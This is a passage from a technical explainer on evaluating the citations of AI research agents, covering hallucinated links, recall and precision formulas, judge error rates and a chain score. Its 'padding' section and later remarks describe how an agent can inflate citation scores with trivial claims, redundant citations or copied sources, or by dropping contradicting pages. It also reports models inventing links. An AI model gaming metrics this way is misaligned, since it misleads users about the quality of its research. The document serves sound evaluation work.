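The researchers also pooled the links from the two deep research agents and found that 10.7% were hallucinated, compared with 4.8% for the eight simpler systems. But Google's agent supplied almost three quarters of the pooled links, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight simpler systems. The gap therefore reflects Google's agent more than deep research in general.

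The study describes its hallucination rates as lower bounds, which seems doubtful because they could be too high. The archive doesn't cover the whole web, so a real page that disappeared before anyone archived it counts as hallucinated. The study may also miss some invented addresses, since a site that blocks robots may return a 403 error for any address. The researchers reopened 383 of the links that had returned this error in an automated browser; 16% showed a real page, and 84% still led to a paywall or another block. The study treats the blocked links as live because the sites were working, but that doesn't show that the individual pages exist.

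A second test covered 168,021 links from three models that answered expert-written questions in 32 fields. The share of links that did not resolve was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By field, the share across all three models ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology, and reached 17.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in healthcare and medicine. The GPT-5.1 figure is less certain because 18% of the model's links led to Reddit, which limits automated requests. The researchers counted those links as working after spot checks, and excluding them would raise the rate to 10.4%.

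The researchers then built a tool, urlhealth, that runs a similar test while a model is still working, so the model can replace bad links. They tried it on 435 of the expert questions. The table uses the tool's own classification, so its starting rates differ from those above. "Unknown" covers links the tool could not classify, mostly because of blocks and time-outs.

| Model | Non-resolving before | Non-resolving after | Unknown after |
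|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

This is a large improvement, although its exact size is unclear. In a separate breakdown of all the links each model proposed, dead and apparently hallucinated links made up 2.4% of GPT-5.1's total. Some of the unknown links will be dead too, since 11% of 600 unknown links from the earlier test were dead when the researchers opened them in an automated browser. If that share holds after correction, another 1% to 2% of each model's links do not work.

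The tool's effectiveness also depends on how well the model uses it. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were still not live. Even a capable model could replace a dead link with any working page, and the study measured only whether the links worked.

A checker who has the trajectory can start with a simpler test, comparing each cited address with those the agent's tools returned. If an address isn't among them, the agent did not retrieve that page during the run. The researchers suggest building this check into the agent so that it can cite only pages it has visited.

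### Relevance and support

The relevance test mainly helps diagnose why a citation failed. If the page is about something else, the agent may have attached the wrong link. If the page is on the right topic but doesn't contain the claim, the agent may have misread it or added something from memory.

Some claims need more than one source. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol. One cited page covers only the first benefit and the other only the second, but together they support the sentence. Onweller and colleagues scored each pair of claim and page separately, so both of these citations would fail. Gao and colleagues joined all the sources cited for a sentence into one text and tested whether it supported the sentence, so their method would correctly count this one as supported.

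Most scoring systems give a zero both to a page that contradicts the claim and to a page that doesn't mention it. A person checking by hand should record contradictions separately, because they suggest that the claim itself may be false.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Citation recall is the share of claims needing a citation that their cited sources support. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute support to their claims. Gao and colleagues turned both into formulas that a program can calculate, as part of a benchmark called ALCE. Suppose an answer contains n claims, and the claim s<sub>i</sub> cites the set of sources C<sub>i</sub>. The function φ(text, claim) equals 1 if the text supports the claim and 0 otherwise. In ALCE, φ is a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another, and the sources are passages of 100 words. A claim's recall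 is

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } C_i \neq \varnothing \text{ and } \phi(\text{concat}(C_i), s_i) = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where "concat" means joining the sources into one text. The recall of the whole answer is the average over its claims:

$$\text{Citation recall} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i$$

For precision, the program looks for irrelevant citations. A citation c in C<sub>i</sub> is irrelevant if it does not support the claim alone and the other citations support the claim without it:

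$$\phi(c, s_i) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(\text{concat}(C_i \setminus \{c\}), s_i) = 1$$

A citation scores 1 if its claim has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Otherwise it scores 0. Writing p<sub>i,j</sub> for the score of the j-th citation of claim i,

$$\text{Citation precision} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j p_{i,j}}{\sum_i |C_i|}$$

The following made-up answer about the Spree has six claims and eight citations, to pages A to H.

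| Claim | What the cited pages say | Recall | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Berlin is the capital of Germany | A states it; B only praises Berlin's nightlife | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| 2. The Spree flows through Berlin | C, D and E each state it | 1 | 3 of 3 |
| 3. The Spree rises in Saxony, passes Cottbus and joins the Havel | F gives Saxony; G gives Saxony and Cottbus; H gives the Havel | 1 | 2 of 3 |
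| 4. The Spree is about 400 kilometres long | No citation | 0 | – |
| 5. Museum Island lies in the Spree | No citation | 0 | – |
| 6. The Spree passes the Reichstag building | No citation | 0 | – |

Recall is 3/6, or 50%, and precision is 6/8, or 75%. Most of the citations are good, but half of the answer has none. Liu and colleagues show an example of the opposite, in which all three statements are fully supported but only three of the eight citations contribute to that support, so recall is 100% and precision is 37.5%.

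Page F scores 0 because G and H support claim 3 without it, even though F supports part of the claim. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their formula penalizes such citations unfairly, and say they had no model that could recognize partial support. Liu and colleagues used human raters, who could recognize it. Their rule counts a partly supporting citation if the sources together fully support the claim and no single source does so alone. F therefore counts, and precision rises to 7/8, or 88%.

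Such differences can change how models rank. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored the same answers with ALCE's formula and with a revised one that does not penalize extra relevant citations. In one comparison of seven models, the revised formula raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's precision from 39.5% to 72.3%, moving it from a distant last place to fourth. Precision figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

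### How padding raises the scores

An agent can raise both recall and precision without doing more research. Suppose the answer about the Spree also stated that Berlin is a city, that Berlin is in Germany, that Germany has a capital and that Berlin is a capital city, citing page A each time. All four claims would pass. Recall would rise from 50% to 70% and precision from 75% to 83%, although the reader would have learned nothing more.

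Repeated citations raise precision but not recall. If the agent added four more pages to claim 2, each saying that the Spree flows through Berlin, precision would again reach 83% and recall would stay at 50%. ALCE allows this on purpose, because people often cite several sources for an important claim. Bragg and colleagues average the scores within each claim before averaging across claims, which removes most of the benefit. Their method, using ALCE's scores for the individual citations, gives the three cited claims in the example an average of 72% both before and after the extra pages are added.

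Leaving a claim uncited can also keep precision higher. If the agent had cited page C for the river's length, and page C did not give it, recall would have stayed at 50% but precision would have fallen to 6/9, or 67%.

The most extreme form of padding is to copy a source and cite it. When Gao and colleagues submitted the top search result as the answer and cited it, citation recall and precision were both 99.4%. When they submitted only its first two sentences, both scores were 98.7%, but the responses contained just 18.9% of the expected short answers, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT.

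Liu and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem in commercial products. When they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution from the pages it cited. The citations were accurate, but the statements didn't answer the question. Of the four search engines, those whose wording was closest to their sources tended to have higher precision, though four are too few to establish a pattern. Recall and precision should therefore be paired with a separate measure of whether the answer addresses the question.

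### Matching quotations

If an answer quotes its source, a program can check whether the quoted words appear there. It usually has to ignore differences in spacing, quotation marks and hyphens at line ends, or genuine quotations will fail. Some benchmarks skip this check. AstaBench bases its citation scores on quotations that the agents supply, but does not verify that the quoted text appears in the source or even that the source exists. Bragg and colleagues therefore discarded the quotations from systems that had no access to real literature.

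Other systems, such as GopherCite, prevent invented quotations. Another is Anthropic's *Citations*, a feature for developers who use its Claude models. Software splits the supplied documents into sentences, and the model indicates which ones it is citing. The software then copies those sentences from the document and records their position. In the documentation's example, the answer that the grass is green comes with the sentence "The grass is green." and its location, characters 0 to 20 of the document. For PDF files, the location is a page number, and scanned pages without extractable text cannot be cited.

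Because the software extracts the text, Anthropic can guarantee that every citation points to a real place in the supplied documents. One customer, the financial software company Endex, told Anthropic that the feature reduced invented sources and formatting problems from 10% to 0%.

The guarantee does not cover whether the quotation supports the claim. A travel article might say, "Many old guidebooks list Bonn as the capital of Germany. They are out of date." An agent could quote the first sentence exactly and cite it for the claim that Bonn is the capital today. The quotation would match, but anyone who read the next sentence would reject the claim. A checker should therefore also read the text around a quotation. This matters even more for web searches, where Anthropic's *Web search tool* returns at most 150 characters of cited text.

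An exact match also does not show that the answer is complete. In its documentation, Anthropic tells developers who extract data from a document to check that each value has at least one citation, because the system does not guarantee one. A quotation check alone would miss claims 4 to 6 in the example about the Spree, since they have no quotations.

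## How far an automated judge can be trusted

A judge model now makes most of the decisions about whether a cited source supports a claim, so its mistakes directly affect citation recall and precision. Those scores mean little until a person has measured how often the judge finds support that isn't there and how often it misses support that is.

### Two kinds of error

A judge can be wrong about whether a source supports a claim. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unsupported claims that it accepts, and its false negative rate (FNR) is the share of supported claims that it rejects. To measure these rates, people label a sample of claims by hand and compare their labels with the judge's.

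Published tests usually condense the result into a single number. One is F1, which for a judge is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here TP is the number of supported claims that the judge accepts, FP the number of unsupported claims it accepts, and FN the number of supported claims it rejects. Another is Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

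$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement, p<sub>o</sub>, is the share of claims that both raters label the same way. The chance agreement, p<sub>e</sub>, is the share they would label the same way if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Kappa can be low even when raters agree about almost everything. In *SimInter* (2026), a study of simulated users, two annotators judged whether the evidence at least partly supported each claim. They agreed on 93.3% of claims, yet their kappa was 0.20. Both accepted nearly every claim, so chance alone would have produced agreement on about 92%.

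### Eight judges and 624 citations

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (July 2026), Leung, Lumer and colleagues compared eight judges on one long report covering 25 topics, from beekeeping to quantum computing. They altered about 60% of the report's claims using 19 types of alteration, such as changing dates, reversing cause and effect, and linking to real pages on the wrong subject. For each of the report's 624 pairs of claim and citation, a judge decided whether the cited page was relevant and whether it supported the claim, for a total of 1,248 decisions.

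One altered claim describes the Taylor series as a finite sum of terms and cites an online calculus textbook. The page covers Taylor series, so it passes the relevance test. But it defines a Taylor series as an infinite sum, so the claim fails the support test.

Six language models produced the first set of labels. They agreed unanimously on 870 decisions and split on 378, 263 about relevance and 115 about support. A human then reviewed all the decisions and settled the disputed ones. In the final labels, 79.3% of the pages are relevant but only 18.4% support their claims, so many of the unaltered claims must have lacked support too.

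The table lists the judges from cheapest to most expensive, with 95% intervals for F1 on support.

| Judge | Relative cost | Relevance F1 | Relevance κ | Support F1 | Support κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.851 | 0.523 | 0.649 (0.56–0.72) | 0.590 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.823 | 0.461 | 0.724 (0.66–0.78) | 0.653 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.908 | 0.636 | 0.710 (0.64–0.78) | 0.649 |
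| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.888 | 0.542 | 0.671 (0.60–0.73) | 0.580 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 0.746 | 0.343 | 0.708 (0.64–0.77) | 0.632 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.819 | 0.463 | 0.670 (0.59–0.75) | 0.615 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.700 | 0.322 | 0.726 (0.65–0.79) | 0.675 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.866 | 0.551 | 0.750 (0.68–0.82) | 0.701 |

Price is a poor guide to accuracy. On support, all the intervals overlap, and Leung and colleagues conclude that the judges are statistically indistinguishable. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because all eight judged the same pairs, and a pair-by-pair comparison could reveal differences despite the overlap.

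Every judge was stricter about relevance than the final labels, accepting between 42.9% and 72.0% of the pages. The prompt may partly explain this, because one of its criteria is whether the page provides supporting information, which overlaps with the support test. The labelling models often disagreed about pages that were on topic but contradicted the claim.

Judges with similar F1 scores on support differ greatly in the kind of error they make. The counts below follow from the published F1 scores, false negative rates and share of supported claims.

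| Support test | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims accepted (FPR) | about 71 of 509 (14%) | about 12 of 509 (2%) |
| Supported claims rejected (FNR) | about 21 of 115 (18%) | about 54 of 115 (47%) |
| All claims accepted | 26% | 12% |

Suppose both judges kept these error rates on an ordinary report whose sources support 60% of its claims. GPT-5.4-mini would mark 55% of the claims as supported, and GPT-OSS-120B would mark 33%. Their F1 scores, which were almost equal on the benchmark, would be 0.86 and 0.69. A developer who used either judge as a training reward would also reward that judge's particular mistakes.

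Leung and colleagues think the main problem in judging support is that judges reject good citations. That describes GPT-OSS-120B well, but GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite accepted more claims than were supported according to the final labels, so each model's false acceptances outnumbered its false rejections.

The rankings also call for some caution because the leaders, GPT-5-mini on relevance and Claude Opus 4.6 on support, were among the six models that produced the first labels, and so helped create the labels used to score them. On the disputed cases, where a person chose the label, GPT-5.4-mini scored highest on support at 0.780, while Opus 4.6 scored 0.672.

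### Correcting an observed pass rate

If the two error rates are known, a checker can work back from the judge's pass rate to the true one. The judge accepts most of the supported claims and some of the unsupported ones:

$$\text{observed} = \text{true} \times (1 - FNR) + (1 - \text{true}) \times FPR$$

Rearranging gives

$$\text{true} = \frac{\text{observed} - FPR}{1 - FPR - FNR}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models.

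Suppose people label 200 claims by hand and find that 140 are supported and 60 are not. The judge rejects 28 of the 140, an FNR of 20%, and accepts 6 of the 60, an FPR of 10%. It then accepts 60% of 1,000 new claims. The estimated share of new claims that are supported is (0.60 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.20), or about 71%. With these error rates, the judge's acceptance rate understates the true share when that share is above one third and overstates it when it is below.

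The correction adjusts the total but does not change individual verdicts. In this example, about 95% of the accepted claims are really supported, but so are 36% of the rejected ones. A person should therefore read the page before deleting a claim that the judge rejected.

The estimate is also less certain than it looks, because it depends on three measured rates. Its approximate standard error is

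$$SE = \frac{1}{1 - FPR - FNR}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2\,FPR(1-FPR)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2\,FNR(1-FNR)}{m_1}}$$

where p is the observed pass rate among n new claims, θ is the corrected rate, and m<sub>0</sub> and m<sub>1</sub> are the numbers of unsupported and supported claims in the hand-labelled sample. In the example, the 95% interval runs from about 63% to 80%.

If the 200 hand-labelled claims were a random sample of the same answers, the checker could report from them alone that 70% of claims were supported, with an interval of 64% to 76%, which is more precise than the corrected figure. Lee and colleagues give a formula for when the correction improves on hand labels alone. For a judge that is equally accurate on supported and unsupported claims, that accuracy must be at least 85%, even in the most favourable case, where half the claims are supported. A less accurate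 judge can still save work if its error rates stay the same across many later batches, or if it is used to find individual claims worth rereading.

### When the correction fails

The formula divides by 1 − FPR − FNR, so a poor judge magnifies every error in the measurements. If both error rates are 45%, the divisor is 0.1, and a change of one percentage point in the observed rate moves the estimate by ten points. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that reported no defects in the work of customer-service agents, although human reviewers confirmed 23. When a judge reports no defects, the correction returns zero or less, whatever the true rate.

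Small samples cause similar problems. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated one of the error rates for a film catalogue from only three labels, and three of the four corrected figures fell below zero.

A large hand-labelled sample does not help if the judge's error rates are different on the new answers. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of supported claims changes, provided that FPR and FNR stay the same. But suppose the hand-labelled claims cite short encyclopedia pages and the new ones cite long court rulings, where the judge overlooks more of the evidence and its FNR rises from 20% to 40%. If 71% of the new claims are supported, the judge accepts about 46%, and correcting that figure with the old error rates gives an estimate of 51%.

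The problem is worse when someone compares two systems using a single set of error rates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges mark two models' answers to biology exam questions. The first model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting those verdicts with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at assessing the first model's answers than the second's.

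Fiedler had better results with PPI++, a method that starts from the average hand label for each model and uses the judge's verdicts to refine it. PPI++ identified the better model but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, which was still too high.

### Whether accuracy transfers between datasets

Some checkers use automatic scorers that need less compute than a general language model. The function φ in the ALCE formulas is one such scorer, an entailment model. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, June 2026) tested whether a scorer that works on one dataset also works on others. It compared eight scorers with human labels from four datasets, which record whether the cited evidence supports each sentence of a generated answer.

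They measured AUROC, the probability that a scorer ranks a random supported claim above a random unsupported one, so 0.5 is chance. The table shows three of the scorers and a prompted judge, Claude Opus 4.8. MNLI is an entailment model, BERTScore compares the wording of two texts using a language model's internal representations, and MiniCheck is a model built to check claims against documents.

| Dataset | Average length of evidence | MNLI | BERTScore | MiniCheck | Opus 4.8 |
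|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | 103 words | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| LFQA | 321 words | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 82 words | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| ExpertQA | 174 words | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

None of the eight scorers stayed close to the best one on every dataset. MNLI came first on AttributedQA but was barely better than guessing on LFQA. The length of the evidence in LFQA may explain this, since MNLI did well again on a fifth dataset, where the answers were long but the evidence was short quotations. But letting MNLI read twice as much text made no difference on LFQA, and four datasets are too few to settle the cause.

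When the scorer with the best average on three datasets was used on the fourth, its AUROC was 0.172 lower than that of the best choice. Selecting a scorer this way was worse than using MNLI on every dataset. A high average on other people's benchmarks is therefore a weak reason to trust a scorer on new material.

The prompted judge did not collapse in this way, but it cost about 100 times as much. It also gave no valid score for 15% of the items, so its figures could make it look better than it is. Asking a second model for confirmation adds limited assurance, because Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 agreed closely with each other on 160 items (κ = 0.83) but only moderately with the human labels (about 0.47).

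### Where people disagree about support

These tests treat human labels as correct, but people also disagree about whether a passage supports a claim. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's labels with those of trained assessors, who marked passages as giving full, partial or no support. The labels matched for 56% of 6,742 citations. The assessors chose "no support" almost twice as often as GPT-4o.

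A second person then re-examined a sample of the disagreements without seeing the earlier labels. For citations that the first assessor had judged unaided, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31% of the time. Some assessors had missed evidence in the middle or at the end of a passage.

On other topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Seeing the label may have helped them notice evidence, or it may have swayed them. The same doubt applies to the human review in the eight-judge benchmark, where the reviewers started from the models' decisions.

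Much of the disagreement between automated judges and annotators is over partial support. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), a judge told to be strict marked 40 of 100 claims as partially supported, while two annotators with the same definitions used that label 10 times and 3 times. Agreement seems to be higher when the evidence is short. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two annotators and a judge compared 70 clinical claims with word-for-word quotations, and pairwise kappa was between 0.81 and 0.86.

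Some cases have no clear answer. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and inspected 344 on which models disputed the published label. Of these, 117 had the wrong label and 159 were ambiguous, so at least 9% of the collection was ambiguous. In one example, the passage calls a football club "United" and the claim calls it the "Red Devils", so a reader has to know Manchester United's nickname to see that they are the same club. Other examples are ambiguous because of rounding, vague wording or a missing surname. Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous cases moved MiniCheck from second to fifth among nine models.

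Experts may also expect more of a source than an automated judge does. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers and a judge agreed on whether the citations fully supported a claim for 69% of claims. When they disagreed, the judge was usually more lenient. In a related comparison of whole reports, agreement on citation recall was lower when the researchers had written the questions themselves, on subjects they knew very well.

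### When the judge already knows the answer

A judge should rely on the cited page, but its knowledge from training can also affect its verdict. If a page wrongly gives Bonn as the capital of Germany, the judge may reject a faithful report of that page. It may also accept "The capital of Germany is Berlin" with a link to a page about night life because the claim is true, even if the page doesn't say so.

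To test whether automated judges follow the answer key they are given, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct answers with wrong ones and told 13 judges to mark responses against the altered key. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The judges' most common mistake was to reject responses that matched the altered key. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement agreed with a judge's prior knowledge, which suggests that this knowledge caused the errors. More detailed instructions and worked examples did not solve the problem.

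The size of the effect in citation checking is uncertain, because a web page is much longer than an answer key and might influence the judge more if it states a fact at length. The eight-judge benchmark cannot measure the effect, because most of its planted errors are false statements about the world. A judge can reject some of these without reading the cited source. For example, it can reject the finite Taylor series using basic calculus, without opening the textbook.

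People have the same weakness. Thakur and colleagues suspect that some assessors marked claims as supported from memory when the passage contained no evidence.

### A calibration routine

A checker can measure a judge before relying on it as follows:

1. Write down what counts as support, including how to treat partial support, simple inferences and claims that are true but absent from the page. Give the same rules to the people and the judge.
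2. Draw a random sample of about 200 claims from the answers to be checked. Have two people label each one from the same page text that the judge will receive, without seeing its verdicts. Record their kappa, settle the disagreements, and keep a list of the cases that remain ambiguous.
3. Fix the judge's model version, prompt and page-length limit, then run it on the sample. If adjusting the prompt seems worthwhile, do so on separate examples, because a prompt tuned on the sample will make the error rates look too low.
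4. Calculate FPR and FNR with their intervals. If the sample contains only a few unsupported claims, label more claims at random until there are enough. Picking out the ones that the judge rejected would distort both rates.
5. Edit a few saved pages so that they state something false. The judge should accept a claim that matches the edited page and reject the true claim that the page no longer supports.
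6. Run the judge on the remaining answers, and report the observed pass rate, the corrected rate and its interval. If the interval is too wide to be useful, rely on the hand labels.
7. Repeat the measurement when the subject area, the type of source, the research agent, the judge or the prompt changes. To compare two agents, measure the judge's error rates separately for each.

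## Scoring the chain from evidence to answer

Citation recall covers only the claims an agent writes, so an agent that skips most of a question's steps can still get full marks for the few sentences it includes. Zhang and colleagues instead measure the share of the question's constraints that a response names, supports and connects to its final answer. They designed this chain score for training agents, but a person with the trajectory can also use it to check a finished response.

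### The three steps

In the first step, a judge model reads the question, its constraints and the final response, and extracts the name that the response gives to each hidden entity. It is told not to infer names that the response only hints at, and names that appear only in the agent's reasoning do not count. A constraint moves to the next step only if the response names every hidden entity in it.

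Next, a program puts the names into the constraints. "E0 took over the oversight of E9 in the early 1970s" becomes "The St. Lawrence Parks Commission took over the oversight of the Thousand Islands Parkway in the early 1970s". The program also collects the links in the response and searches the trajectory for any text the agent's tools returned for those pages. The judge receives this text with the completed constraints and decides whether the text fully supports each one.

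The last step checks the connections and needs no model. The program draws a graph with a point for each named entity and each supported constraint, and a line from each constraint to every entity in it. It then runs a breadth-first search, which explores a graph outward from a starting point. The search begins at the final answer and marks every supported constraint that mentions it. It then marks the other entities in those constraints, then any further supported constraints that mention those entities, and so on until it finds nothing new. Supported constraints that the search never reaches earn no credit. The score is

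$$\text{Chain score} = \frac{|\mathcal{R}_{\text{connect}}|}{|\mathcal{R}_q|}$$

where R<sub>q</sub> is the full list of constraints for the question and R<sub>connect</sub> is the set that the search reached. The full list stays in the denominator, so an agent cannot raise its score by leaving out the parts it failed to support.

The third step gives no credit for things that fit one line of the question but are unrelated to the answer. For example, many hospitals are named Hôtel-Dieu, and an agent could name the one in Paris and cite a good page about it. That would satisfy constraint 2 of the Kingston list, which requires only a medical establishment whose name suggests a "God's guesthouse". But the Paris hospital never moved to a college in Kingston, so constraint 3 would fail, as would constraint 1, about the fundraiser. The search could not then reach constraint 2.

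Research on search behaviour supports the idea behind this step. *SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns 1,350 runs by search agents into graphs that show which search results fed into later queries and into the answer. It compares two measures of how many constraints an agent worked on. One counts every constraint used in any query in the run, and the other counts only those on the longest path to the answer. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard search questions with short answers, the first measure ranked a correct run above an incorrect run by the same agent only 46% of the time, which is no better than chance. The second did so 76% of the time. Both measures use queries rather than citations, so they are indirect evidence for the chain score.

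### Two answers to the Kingston question

Zhang and colleagues print two responses to the Kingston question, both with the correct final answer. The nine constraints from the earlier example can be used to score them.

The first agent took 21 rounds and wrote a short explanation that names three of the ten hidden entities: Highway 401, the Thousand Islands Parkway and the St. Lawrence Parks Commission. In its reasoning, the agent considered Ottawa and St. Paul as the city, then settled for citing the transfer of the road, "which is the core". Only constraints 8 and 9 have all their entities named. Constraint 7 fails because the explanation names Highway 401 but not the bus depot. The page cited for the parkway supports constraints 8 and 9, so the score is 2/9, or 22%.

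The second agent took 41 rounds, named all ten entities and cited eight different pages. If the judge accepts every constraint, the search runs from the commission to the parkway, the highway, the depot, the transit system and the city, and from there to the college, the hospital and the fundraiser, for a score of 9/9.

This answer is weakest on constraint 6, which requires the transit system to connect to an intercity depot on a boulevard named after a historical figure. The page cited for the depot lists Kingston Transit as a connection but mentions John Counter Boulevard only as an address. The response adds that John Counter was a notable politician, and a strict judge might find nothing in the cited text to confirm this.

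If the judge rejects constraint 6 for this reason, the search gets from the commission to the depot and stops there. Constraints 1 to 5 still have good sources, but no supported constraint links them to the answer. Only constraints 7, 8 and 9 count, so the score drops to 3/9 even though the judge accepted eight of the nine constraints. The table shows the long answer's score for each constraint the judge could reject on its own.

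| Rejected constraint | Constraints still connected | Chain score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 4 | 8 | 89% |
| 3 (hospital, college and city) | 6 | 67% |
| 5 (city and transit) | 4 | 44% |
| 6 (transit and depot) | 3 | 33% |
| 7 (depot and highway) | 2 | 22% |
| 8 (highway and parkway) | 1 | 11% |
| 9 (parkway and commission) | 0 | 0% |

Rejecting one of the nine constraints cuts the score from 100% to 49% on average. Constraint 9 is the only one that mentions the final answer, so the search cannot proceed without it.

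If the judge rejects constraint 7, the long answer gets the same score as the short one. A checker can tell them apart by reporting how many constraints passed each step. The short answer has two named, two supported and two connected, while the long answer would have nine, eight and two. The long answer's counts suggest a single broken link, and a person can read the relevant page to see whether the judge was right.

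The score depends as much on how the constraints are worded as on the judge's verdict. Suppose constraint 6 were split in two, with one constraint linking the transit system to the depot and the other describing the boulevard. A judge with the same doubt about John Counter would reject only the second. The search would pass through the first, and the score would be 9/10 instead of 3/9.

The shape of the question also affects the score. The Kingston question is close to a single line of steps, a structure Sang and colleagues call sequential, so a failure near the answer disconnects almost all the other steps from it. If the question were instead what they call parallel, with all nine constraints describing the answer directly, one rejection would remove only a ninth of the score. The same score on a sequential question and a parallel one can therefore reflect very different amounts of supported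 research.

### What the judge reads

To decide on support, the judge is given the pooled text of all the cited pages but not the response, so it cannot check which sentence each link follows. If the agent had swapped its links for the hospital and the highway, a reader who followed them would find both sentences unsupported, but the chain score would stay the same. Pooling does help with constraints that need more than one source.

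The judge also does not test the agent's own sentences. In the long Kingston answer, the agent wrote that the parkway "was originally part of Highway 401" and later became Highway 2S. The road had the number 2S from 1948, four years before it became part of Highway 401. This small mistake does not lower the agent's score, because constraint 8 requires only that a section of the highway later became a separate road. Citation recall would test the agent's sentence, so it makes sense to report both measures.

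Only text that the agent saw counts as evidence. That includes search snippets, the opened part of a page and the passages around keyword matches. An agent gets no credit for citing a page it never retrieved. It also gets no credit for a fact beyond the first 10,000 characters of a page it opened, unless another tool call returned that passage. A reader who follows the link may therefore find support that the score leaves out.

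The program uses at most 20 links from each response, because an agent could otherwise cite a huge number of pages in the hope that some would help. The limit probably made little difference in the BrowseComp runs that Zhang and colleagues analysed, where the agents cited about four pages on average. It could matter for a deep research report with hundreds of links, because the program might ignore the only page that supports an important step.

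The names in the response do not have to match the entities used to build the question, whereas *STAMP* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) requires a match. Its judge compares each name with a reference value, allowing for abbreviations and spelling differences, and then looks for support on the cited pages. For each supporting page, a program finds the search or page visit where it first appeared, which shows where in the run the agent found its evidence.

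Comparing intermediate entities with reference values catches a wrong entity even when the agent has a plausible source for it. The chain score doesn't need reference values, but it misses some of these errors.

### Connected chains with wrong answers

A connection in the graph means that two constraints mention the same entity. It does not mean that the constraints together prove the answer.

Take the question "Which river flows through the capital of Germany?", with the constraints "E1 is the capital of Germany" and "E0 flows through E1". Suppose an agent finds one page that wrongly gives Bonn as the current capital and another that correctly says the Rhine flows through Bonn. It names Bonn and the Rhine and cites both pages. Both constraints are named, supported and connected, so the wrong answer scores 2/2. Zhang and colleagues would catch this mistake in training, because they give credit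 for the chain only if the final answer matches the reference answer, but a person with a new question has no reference answer to check against.

An answer can also fit all the constraints without being the only one that does. The Havel flows through Berlin too, so an agent that answers "the Havel" can score 2/2 with accurate sources. The chain score tests only whether an answer fits the description, so the agent would need further searches to rule out other candidates.

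Evidence against the answer has little effect on the score. As in most scoring systems, a page that contradicts a constraint earns no credit, and a page that the agent read but did not cite does not count at all. An agent could therefore leave out the one page that disagrees with the rest without lowering its score. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) describes a graph whose links show whether each piece of evidence supports or undermines a claim. A model labels these links by going through the agent's trajectory, and it marks missing evidence separately. A checker using this graph can distinguish a constraint with no evidence from one that the agent's own findings contradict.

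Agents sometimes stick with an answer after finding evidence against it. In one run that Sang and colleagues examined, the agent decided without evidence that the clues pointed to Bruno Mars and Silk Sonic. It kept collecting facts about them even after its searches returned information that contradicted the question. The run still scored well on their measures, which assess how the agent organized its search, not whether the evidence fits. They audited 100 runs in which these measures disagreed with the outcome, and 68 were well-organized runs with wrong answers. The chain score might catch some of these because its judge has to find support for each constraint, but the judge would see only the pages the agent cited.

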